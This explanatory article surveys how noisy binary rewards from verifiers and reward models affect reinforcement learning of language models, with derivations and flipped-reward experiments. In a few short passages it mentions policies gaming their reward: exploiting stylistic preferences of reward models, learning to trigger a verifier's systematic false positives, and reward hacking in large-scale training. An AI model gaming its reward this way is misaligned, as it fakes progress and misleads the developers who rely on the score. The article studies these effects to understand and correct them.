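# Noisy binary reward models in reinforcement learning of language models: effects and remedies

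## What does it mean for a binary reward model to be 75 percent accurate?

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, often to improve their mathematics, programming and reasoning. The simplest score is binary, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program that assigns the scores makes mistakes. It may reject a right answer written in an unfamiliar notation, or reward a wrong one that looks convincing. Rewards with such errors are called noisy. Several publicly available reward models misjudge between a fifth and well over a third of answers when half the answers are right.

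Research on the consequences is recent and covers a narrow range of models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family of open models, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters.

### The training loop

The policy is the language model being trained. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides each pass through the training loop into four steps. First, the policy receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and samples several answers, called rollouts. Second, a verifier, which can be any program that issues a right-or-wrong reward, gives each rollout a 1 or a 0. Third, the algorithm converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout scored than some baseline. Fourth, the update adjusts the policy's weights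 to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train its reasoning model, compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. For G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

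Suppose the group size G is 16, as it was for DeepSeek-R1, and the verifier rewards four of the 16 rollouts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other twelve gets −0.58. If all 16 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If only one rollout is rewarded, it gets an advantage of +3.87, whether its answer is correct or the verifier rewarded a wrong one.

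Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. DeepSeek-R1's rollouts could be up to 32,768 tokens long in the first stage of its training, so one wrong reward can move the probabilities of thousands of tokens in the wrong direction.

The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second model, the critic or value model, which is trained to predict how much reward to expect from an unfinished answer. The critic may be a small extra output attached to the policy, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), however, the critic is typically as large as the policy, and GRPO saves computation by not using one.

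*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). It still subtracts the group mean, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or by the length of the answer as GRPO does when it adds up the tokens. In the example above, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Liu and colleagues objected to dividing by the standard deviation because this gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail.

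Most versions of these algorithms also restrain the policy in two ways. Clipping limits a single update. The algorithm computes the ratio between a token's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ε sets the permitted range. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops earning credit once its probability has risen by a fifth. As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range. Settings vary enormously. DeepSeek-AI set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which lets the ratio climb to 11, and reported that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens while higher ones risked instability.

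The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. It subtracts from the objective a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model that training started from. Researchers usually include the penalty because a learned reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty helps to stabilise learning when the reward model is noisy. Liu and colleagues left it out because a rule-based checker has no training distribution for the policy to move away from, though such a checker can still make errors. DeepSeek-AI kept a very light penalty (β of 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

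### Where the zeros and ones come from

Rules are the simplest verifiers. For DeepSeek-R1's mathematics problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule checked it against the known answer. For programming problems, a test suite runs the code and checks whether it passes. A language model can also serve as a verifier. A developer prompts it to judge the response, often giving it the reference answer, and uses its yes or no as the reward.

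A reward model is a network trained to score answers. Its raw output is usually a number on a continuous scale, so producing a binary reward requires a cut-off. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) used three public reward models and set the cut-off for each at zero, so positive scores became a reward of 1 and negative scores a reward of 0. The cut-off is part of the verifier, because raising it makes the same network reject more right answers and accept fewer wrong ones.

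There are two main arguments for discarding the size of the score, even though doing so looks wasteful. The first is that it makes the verifier harder to hack, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many systems collapse rewards to 0 and 1 for this reason. Under a continuous score, the policy can gain a little reward from every stylistic touch that the reward model favours, whereas under a cut-off a touch helps only when it lifts the answer's score past the threshold. DeepSeek-AI used no neural reward model at all for reasoning tasks, having observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. The second argument is that binary rewards are convenient, because answers in mathematics and code are objectively right or wrong, as El Mansouri and colleagues point out,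 and a binary reward lets researchers count the verifier's errors.

The drawback of rule-based checks is that they are brittle. Cai and colleagues give the example of a rule that marks 12/36 wrong because the reference answer is 1/3. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that many tasks have partly correct or alternative answers, to which an all-or-nothing check gives too little credit.

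### Two error rates, and what accuracy leaves out

Write r* for the clean reward, the one that an error-free verifier would give. A binary verifier can then go wrong in two ways. The false positive rate, ρ+, is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. The false negative rate, ρ−, is the share of right answers that it rejects. Let p be the share of rollouts that are right, which is the policy's own success rate. Three summary figures follow:

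accuracy = p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)(1 − ρ+)

precision = p(1 − ρ−) / [p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+]

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Accuracy is the share of all rollouts that the verifier marks correctly. Precision is the share of rewarded rollouts that deserve the reward. The third figure, J, is Youden's index, which is the chance that a right answer earns a reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers at a higher rate. Rad and colleagues build their theory of noisy training on J because, under random errors, it determines the strength and direction of the training signal.

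On a balanced test set, where p is one half, J is twice the accuracy minus one. If the errors are also symmetric, so that ρ+ equals ρ−, a verifier with 85 percent accuracy errs on 15 percent of right answers and 15 percent of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.70. At 75 percent accuracy J is 0.50, and at 65 percent it is 0.30. Accuracy overstates how good weaker verifiers are, because random guessing already scores 50 percent. A ten-point drop in accuracy from 75 to 65 percent removes two fifths of the verifier's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

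When right and wrong answers are not equally common, accuracy no longer determines J. If a policy solves a quarter of its problems, a verifier that rejects every answer is 75 percent accurate and has a J of 0. On the same rollouts, a verifier that accepts every right answer and a third of the wrong ones is also 75 percent accurate, but its J is 0.67. A reported accuracy of 75 percent is therefore compatible with any J from 0 to 0.67.

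### Four measured verifiers

Actual verifiers are seldom symmetric. El Mansouri and colleagues measured Nvidia's AceMath-7B-RM and an 8-billion-parameter RLHFlow model that scores an answer by its outcome, both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They also measured RM-Mistral-7B on the programming problems of APPS. Gupta and Joshi quote a pair of rates from Cai and colleagues for a language model acting as verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the measured rates and what they imply if they stay fixed while the policy's success rate changes.

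| Verifier | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Accuracy, policy right 10% of the time | Accuracy, 50% (balanced) | Accuracy, 90% | Precision, policy right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM (maths) | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 94% | 79% | 65% | 77% |
| Language-model verifier (maths) | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 | 68% | 75% | 82% | 22% |
| RLHFlow 8B (maths) | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 77% | 73% | 69% | 26% |
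| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.53 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 50% | 62% | 74% | 14% |

The RLHFlow model shows that a reward model's accuracy can fall while the share of its rewards that go to right answers rises. Suppose the policy produces 1,000 rollouts, 100 right and 900 wrong. The reward model accepts about 68 of the right answers and about 194 of the wrong ones. It therefore marks about 773 rollouts correctly, an accuracy of about 77 percent, but only about 26 percent of its 262 rewards go to right answers. Rejecting all 1,000 would have been 90 percent accurate. If the policy improves until it is right 90 percent of the time, the same reward model, with the same error rates, is only 69 percent accurate, but about 97 percent of its rewards go to right answers. J is 0.46 in both cases.

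A reward with 26 percent precision can still be useful. A right answer has a 68 percent chance of being rewarded and a wrong one a 22 percent chance, and this gap separates them in training. Wrong answers collect most of the rewards only because there are so many more of them.

Ranking verifiers by accuracy can therefore be very misleading. AceMath-7B-RM has the highest J of the four and would be the most accurate when the policy is weak. For a policy that is right 90 percent of the time, it would be the least accurate, behind even RM-Mistral-7B, which rewards more than half of all wrong programs. J is the better single number for describing a verifier because, unlike accuracy, it does not depend on how often the policy succeeds. However, J does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. AceMath-7B-RM and the language-model verifier have fairly close balanced accuracy, but AceMath-7B-RM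 errs almost entirely by rejecting correct outputs, while the language-model verifier errs mainly by accepting wrong ones.

The measured rates also call for some caution. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of each data set and corrupted half of the correct answers to get equal numbers of right and wrong ones, changing numbers in the mathematics and planting bugs in the code. A policy's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. For GSM8K, this gave 747 answers of each kind, from which they derive a guarantee, at 95 percent confidence, that the estimate of J is within about 0.11 of the truth. This is a worst-case bound, but under it the ranges for AceMath-7B-RM (0.48 to 0.70) and the RLHFlow model (0.35 to 0.57) overlap.

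### Error rates elsewhere

In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. In another study, rule-based checkers for mathematics had a precision of at least 0.99 and accepted on average 86 to 93 percent of correct answers, but on general science questions they accepted only 35 to 58 percent. Small configuration choices also have a large effect. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

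An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5 percent of them were right. This differs from the false negative rate, ρ−, which is the share of right answers that are rejected. Like precision, the 38.5 percent figure depends on the policy's success rate.

Test suites tend to err in the other direction, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. The original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3 percent of the base-model samples that an extended suite rejected, though inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. When a language model wrote additional tests to close gaps in agentic coding tasks, 61.9 percent of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

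Language models acting as judges more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones, though AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scorer, errs more often by rejecting. Error rates can also be much lower than those in the table. One judge, which the researchers who studied it called weak, graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Compared with a panel of frontier models, it had a false positive rate of 10.3 percent and a false negative rate of 6.8 percent. On science questions, the rates were 19.8 and 4.4 percent.

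A last example from the survey is a form of training that has no trusted answer key and uses the policy's own majority answer to each question instead. At the start of one such run, only 37 percent of the majority answers were right, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. The policy's wrong answers were so scattered that they rarely matched a wrong key, so most of them correctly received a reward of 0.

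J is independent of the policy's success rate only if ρ+ and ρ− stay constant, and some evidence suggests that they do not. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that works without a reference answer. As the model producing the answers grew stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68 to 17 percent, so ρ+ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The same verifier rejected 49 percent of right answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest. The study compared generators outside reinforcement learning, so it is only suggestive of what happens during a training run, but it shows that a single pair of error rates can hide large differences between generators and between problems.

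A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on a feature of the answer, such as its notation or opening words. The rates ρ+ and ρ− include both kinds, but a policy can adapt only to the systematic ones, which it can sometimes learn to trigger.

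## How does random label noise change the training signal?

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. They also add randomness to each individual update.

### The average update shrinks by a factor of J

Write r̃ for the reward that the verifier actually issues. A right answer (r* = 1) earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ−, and a wrong answer (r* = 0) earns one with probability ρ+. One formula covers both cases:

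E[r̃ | r*] = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) r* = ρ+ + J r*

The errors add ρ+ to every answer's expected reward and narrow the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to J.

The next step is to subtract the baseline. If a share p of the policy's answers is right, the mean clean reward is p and the mean noisy reward is ρ+ + J p. The expected noisy advantage is therefore

(ρ+ + J r*) − (ρ+ + J p) = J (r* − p)

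The added ρ+ enters each reward and the group mean in the same way, so it cancels exactly for a group of any size. This leaves J times the clean advantage in Dr. GRPO, r* − p. In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, the clean advantages were +0.75 and −0.25. With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25, J is 0.5, so the expected noisy advantages are +0.375 and −0.125.

The last step goes from advantages to the gradient. A policy-gradient update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the direction in weight space that makes the rollout more probable, then averages over rollouts. Among right answers, a random error is equally likely whatever the text of the answer, and the same holds among wrong ones. The errors are therefore unrelated to the directions, and J comes out of the average as a common factor:

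average noisy gradient = J × clean gradient

El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for Dr. GRPO. On average, a verifier with a J of 0.5 gives a policy gradient in the same direction as a perfect verifier's, but half as large. The same reasoning applies to PPO if its critic has learned to predict the noisy reward, since the critic's prediction then includes the same ρ+.

### GRPO's loss depends on how hard the prompt is

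GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and noise changes that too. The clean standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)). The noisy reward is still either 0 or 1, with mean μ = ρ+ + J p, so its standard deviation is σ̃ = √(μ(1 − μ)). The average GRPO gradient is therefore the clean one multiplied by

J σ / σ̃

The same factor can be derived more quickly from the objective that GRPO maximizes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, with binary rewards, GRPO performs gradient ascent on 2 arcsin √p, an increasing function of the success rate p, at least when groups are very large. Noise replaces p with ρ+ + J p inside the square root. This changes the slope with respect to p from 1/σ to J/σ̃, which multiplies it by J σ/σ̃.

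With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25 again, σ and σ̃ are both 0.5 on medium prompts, where the policy is right half the time. The factor is 0.50, the same as for Dr. GRPO, so these prompts lose half their signal. On hard prompts, where the policy is right 10 percent of the time, σ is 0.30, μ is 0.30 and σ̃ is 0.46. The factor falls to about 0.33, so these prompts lose about two thirds of their signal.

When the error rates are unequal, the loss shifts towards hard or easy prompts. The table gives the GRPO factor for three artificial verifiers with the same J and for the four measured verifiers described earlier, assuming all their errors are random.

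| Verifier | J (the Dr. GRPO factor) | GRPO factor, policy right 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| False positives only (ρ+ = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| False negatives only (ρ− = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (maths) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Language-model verifier (maths) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
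| RLHFlow 8B (maths) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

False positives do the most damage on hard prompts, where the policy gives many wrong answers that could each be rewarded by mistake, and false negatives do the most on easy prompts, where many answers are right. AceMath-7B-RM rarely accepts a wrong answer, and on hard prompts it preserves about twice as much of the signal as the language-model verifier, although their J values are fairly close. A strict verifier is therefore the better choice under GRPO for a policy that still fails most of its problems.

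Noise also changes how GRPO weights prompts relative to one another. With clean rewards, the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is 1/σ, which is 3.3 when the policy is right 10 percent of the time and 2.0 when it is right half the time. Liu and colleagues objected to this extra weight on very easy or very hard prompts. With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25, the gaps become 1.09 and 1.00. The extra weight nearly disappears because σ̃, unlike σ, stays well above zero on prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

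These factors use the true mean and standard deviation, which a small group can only estimate. Davis and Recht also derive the exact weights for finite groups. For groups of eight with ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25, their weights give a factor of about 0.42 instead of 0.33 when the policy is right 10 percent of the time. The reduction is smaller because a small clean group often contains no right answer, so even clean GRPO falls short of its full theoretical advantage on hard prompts.

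### Noise produces updates where there is nothing to learn

Under clean rewards, a group of eight wrong answers all get 0, and implementations typically mask or skip such a prompt, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). With a ρ+ of 0.25, the chance that all eight still get 0 is 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent. In the other 90 percent of cases, the verifier rewards at least one wrong answer, and practically never all eight, so the update favours some wrong answers over others at random.

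If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier mistakenly rewards one, that answer gets a GRPO advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, the same values as if the rewarded answer were right. When the policy is right 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of groups of eight contain no right answer. About 39 percent of all groups contain no right answer but still produce an arbitrary update because the verifier wrongly rewards some of their answers.

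Label noise also distorts the update for groups that contain a right answer. Suppose one answer is right, seven are wrong, and both error rates are 0.25. The verifier marks all eight correctly only 10 percent of the time. In 22 percent of cases it rejects the right answer and rewards at least one wrong one, so the update makes the right answer less probable. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that even with clean rewards, GRPO's update is unreliable when successes are rare, because it depends on very few samples, often just one. Clipping and a KL penalty can reduce the weight of some terms in the update, but they do not remove this kind of noise.

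Arbitrary updates cancel out over many groups, which is why they do not appear in the average gradient. They do make the gradient harder to estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues split the variance of the noisy reward into two parts:

σ̃² = J² p(1 − p) + [p ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p) ρ+(1 − ρ+)]

The first part of the variance comes from real differences between right and wrong answers, and the part in brackets comes from the verifier's errors. With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25, real differences account for 25 percent of the variance when the policy is right half the time, but only 11 percent when it is right 10 percent of the time. These shares are the squares of the GRPO factors, 0.50 and 0.33. For an update as reliable as one without label noise, the policy needs roughly four times as many rollouts in the first case and nine times as many in the second.

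The same multiples apply to Dr. GRPO, because leaving out the division by the standard deviation changes the size of the update but not its signal-to-noise ratio. On hard prompts, Dr. GRPO's average gradient shrinks only by the factor J, but the variance of its rewards rises from 0.09 to 0.21 when the policy is right 10 percent of the time. The signal-to-noise ratio often matters more than the size of the update, because optimisers such as AdamW, which El Mansouri and colleagues used, divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. This largely undoes a uniform shrinkage but cannot separate signal from noise.

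According to Rad and colleagues, sampling more rollouts per prompt shrinks the random fluctuations around the average path in proportion to 1/√G, where G is the group size. Halving the fluctuations therefore takes four times as many rollouts.

### Learning, drift or collapse

Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how the share of wrong answers to a prompt changes under GRPO. The equation shows where training ends, which the average update at one moment does not. The derivation treats each prompt as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with uncertain rewards. Each option is a recurring way of answering the prompt, such as a solution method, and training moves probability between the options.

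In the simplest version there are just two options, a right answer and a wrong one. Let w = 1 − p be the share of wrong answers, and let a single adjustable number z control it through w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expected advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ̃, as in the derivation above. The average update moves z by −η w(1 − w) J/σ̃, where η is the learning rate. The factor w(1 − w) is small when nearly all answers are of one kind, since there is then little to compare. A small change in z, in turn, changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Together these give

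dw/dt = −η (J/σ̃) [w(1 − w)]²

When there are several right and several wrong options, the right-hand side gains another factor, which measures how concentrated the policy is among the right options and among the wrong ones. This factor is always positive, so it affects the speed of training but not its direction. When J is positive, the probability left on the wrong options spreads evenly among them, which slows their removal, while the right option that was most probable at the start takes probability from the other right ones.

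Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, the average update is zero, but individual groups still produce updates, so the policy changes at random. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift in a small population. If J is negative, the share of wrong answers rises towards 100%.

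Symmetric verifiers with an accuracy of 65 to 85 percent have a J between 0.30 and 0.70, which is well inside the learning regime. Rad and colleagues call this regime "rate, not fate" because noise slows learning but does not change the policy that training eventually reaches. As a rule of thumb, they estimate that a J of 0.5 requires about twice as many steps.

For most of training that estimate is too optimistic. At any given success rate, the ratio of noisy to clean speed is the GRPO factor J σ/σ̃, which falls well below J at the extremes when both kinds of error occur. In the two-option equation with ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25, the policy takes about 2.4 times as long as with clean rewards to go from 10 to 90 percent right, and about 5.8 times as long to go from 90 to 99 percent. With clean rewards, σ shrinks as the policy approaches perfection, and dividing by it amplifies the few mistakes that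 remain. False negatives prevent this amplification by keeping σ̃ well above zero, so the delay grows. Late in training, w falls in proportion to 1/t² with clean rewards but only to 1/t with false negatives.

### What the equation assumes

The equation describes the average path of training with small steps and fresh rollouts from the current policy. Under those conditions, Rad and colleagues find that clipping has only a second-order effect, though larger steps could make it more important. They also treat each prompt separately, although in a real model an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Training can improve the policy only if it sometimes finds a right answer at the start. Otherwise w starts at exactly 1 and stays there, whatever the verifier's quality, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

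J must also stay positive on each individual prompt, which a good average does not guarantee. If the answer key for a prompt is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so ρ− is 1 and J for that prompt is −ρ+, which is zero or negative. J can also change during training, in which case the equation gives only the direction at each moment. For the earlier verifier whose ρ+ reached 0.83 with stronger models, any ρ− above 0.17 would make J negative.

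The most restrictive assumption is that errors are random. Gupta and Joshi point out that no comparable theory exists for false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. With such errors, ρ+ depends on what the policy has learned to write, so a favourable J at the start of training is weak evidence of how training will end.

### A KL penalty lowers the endpoint

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed KL penalty, a policy trained on noisy rewards settles at a strictly lower success rate than one trained on clean rewards. This conclusion is less reassuring than "rate, not fate", and their analysis includes the KL penalty, which the basic equation of Rad and colleagues leaves out.

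They build on a result for clean rewards from Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Mroueh leaves out clipping and assumes that each round of training finds the policy that exactly maximises the expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The solution takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by an exponential of the advantage divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. It is easiest to read in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the reference model's success rate is p_ref and the current policy's standard deviation is σ, the next round gives

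log-odds(p_next) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1/(β σ)

Training reaches a fixed point when another round reproduces the same success rate. With noisy rewards, El Mansouri and colleagues obtain the same recursion with a smaller last term:

log-odds(p_next) = log-odds(p_ref) + J/(β σ̃)

Both versions include a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero, omitted here.

The proof compares the last terms by splitting σ̃² into its two parts. This shows that σ̃ is larger than J σ whenever the verifier makes random errors, so J/σ̃ is smaller than 1/σ. From any given starting point, a noisy round therefore ends at a lower success rate than a clean one, and the noisy fixed point lies below the clean one. It still lies above the reference model's success rate, because J/(β σ̃) is positive. However, Mroueh shows that the clean recursion can have several fixed points, almost always including a success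 rate of 1. The ordering is guaranteed only between the lowest noisy and lowest clean fixed points, and between the highest noisy and highest clean ones.

Mroueh also checked the clean recursion by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The success rate rose from 21 to 37.5 percent in one pass through the data. It quickly reached 100 percent on some prompts, oscillated on others, and barely changed on those that the model never solved at the start, as the recursion predicts.

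The endpoint is lower because noise weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the KL penalty. With Dr. GRPO, the policy maximises J times the clean reward minus β times the divergence, which has the same solution as maximising the clean reward minus β/J times the divergence. A J of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to doubling the KL penalty. Multiplying β by J would, in theory, restore the clean endpoint, but not the lost speed or the signal-to-noise ratio. El Mansouri and colleagues correct the reward itself, and suggest adapting the regularisation to the noise as future work.

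### Why the two results are compatible

The results describe different training set-ups. Without a KL penalty and with unlimited training, nothing opposes the reward, so even a weak reward signal eventually moves the policy as far as it can go. With a fixed penalty, the policy stops where the reward and the penalty balance, which is closer to the reference model when the reward signal is weaker. Rad and colleagues also find such a balance when they add a KL penalty to their equation. The share of wrong answers settles between 0 and 1, at a point that depends on J. This point is below the reference model's share if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. Gupta and Joshi also reconcile the results this way, and add that longer training alone need not close the gap when there is a penalty.

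However, "strictly lower" can mean only negligibly lower. If the reference model is right 10 percent of the time and the verifier has ρ+ = ρ− = 0.25, iterating the two recursions with a β of 1 shows the clean policy settling at a success rate of 45 percent and the noisy one at 24 percent. With a β of 0.25, the clean policy reaches practically 100 percent and the noisy one 90 percent. With a β of 0.1, the noisy policy also exceeds 99.9 percent. El Mansouri and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in their experiments, where the predicted difference is far too small to measure.

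The fixed-point theorem therefore cannot by itself explain a loss of several percentage points under such a light penalty. Unfinished training is a more likely cause. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data with only five rollouts per prompt, so arbitrary updates had little opportunity to average out. Even when the theoretical endpoint is the same, a run of fixed length can end lower under noise because the policy makes less progress toward that endpoint. The experiments of Rad and colleagues have the same limitation, since they used no KL penalty but stopped after 1,410 steps. The researchers leave open whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

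## How much performance is lost when rewards are flipped at random?

Several research groups have measured the loss by taking a task with a dependable checker, flipping some of its rewards during training (1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1), and testing the trained model with the original checker. Flipping a share f of all rewards leaves a J of 1 − 2f, which is 0.8 at 10 percent flips, 0.4 at 30 percent and zero at 50 percent.

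### Flipping all the answers to a question together

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO with four rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They chose questions at random and reversed the rewards of all four rollouts for each. The model's score on MATH-500 started at about 5 percent and peaked at 75.85 percent with clean rewards and 72.02 percent with 40 percent of the questions flipped. A verifier with a J of only 0.2 therefore lowered the peak score by less than four points. With 50 percent flipped, training failed, as theory predicts for a J of zero. On two harder tests, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA and the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, scores fluctuated so much that the run with 20 percent flipped peaked above the clean one.

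Peak scores make noisy runs look better than they are, because a curve that fluctuates more is more likely to reach a high point by chance. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, therefore also averaged two fixed evaluations late in training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP programming exercises, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per exercise and no KL penalty. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed, so it was not strictly binary. A group flip reversed every test result for all 16 rollouts.

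The average test score on 90 validation problems was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with clean rewards. Group flips at rates from 5 to 20 percent lowered the final score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, where one point is 0.01. The loss was 1.4 points at 25 percent, 2.0 at 30 percent and 8.4 at 40 percent. These estimates are imprecise because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20 percent flips, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

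When 50 percent of rewards were flipped, the average score fell to 0.355, and scores varied greatly between runs. The reward still carried some information because Plesner and colleagues never flipped the fixed penalty of −0.25 for answers without a code block, so the policy could still learn to produce one.

The size of the loss also depends on the measure. With 40 percent of rewards flipped, the peak share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 81.4 to 75.6 percent, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 89.4 percent. The policy trained on noisy rewards could still find correct programs for as many problems, but less reliably.

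Plesner and colleagues ran a smaller check on GPQA with a related algorithm, GSPO. Clean training raised the peak score from 54.0 to 60.0 percent, and runs with 5 and 30 percent group flips reached 60.4 and 60.3 percent. Each result comes from a single run, and clean training gained only six points, so a modest loss from the flips could easily go undetected.

### Flipping one answer at a time

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for every answer to a question together because they thought that flipping individual answers' rewards would hardly count as noise. They argued that rewarding only some of the right answers to a question makes rewards sparser, which slows convergence but has little effect on the final model. They offered no experiment to support this.

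Later experiments contradict it, at least for GRPO. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10 percent of individual rollouts, the peak score fell by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 points for GLM4 9B. Flipping 10 percent of individual test results lowered the scores by 4.6 and 3.0 points, while group flips at the same rate lowered them by only 0.9 and 0.5 points. The results for individual flips rest on only one or two runs each, but all four losses are larger than those from group flips.

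Rad and colleagues also flipped the rewards of individual rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, and ran each setting five times. The model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training and 20.8 percent after clean training. With a J of 0.7 it reached 18.6 percent. With a J of 0.3 it reached 16.0 percent when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when all were false positives. With a J of zero it reached 13.4 percent, close to its score before training.

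The table compares these results by the share of the clean run's improvement that each noisy run kept.

| Study | Model and task | What was flipped | J | Clean score | Noisy score | Share of clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues (peaks) | Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues (late average) | Qwen3 8B, code | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 95% |
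| Plesner and colleagues (late average) | Qwen3 8B, code | 40% of groups | 0.2 | 89.0 | 80.6 | 79% |
| Plesner and colleagues (peaks) | Qwen3 8B, code | 10% of single rollouts | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 91% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, code | Single rollouts, ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.1 | 0.7 | 20.8 | 18.6 | 73% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, code | Single rollouts, ρ− = 0.7 | 0.3 | 20.8 | 16.0 | 40% |
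| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, code | Single rollouts, ρ+ = 0.7 | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 23% |

The losses in the last three rows are so large partly because of the unit of flipping and partly because of when training stopped. In the runs of Rad and colleagues, accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so any delay in learning shows up as a loss. In the mathematics experiment, scores had levelled off within 150 steps, and a noisy run that learns more slowly can catch up once the clean run stops improving.

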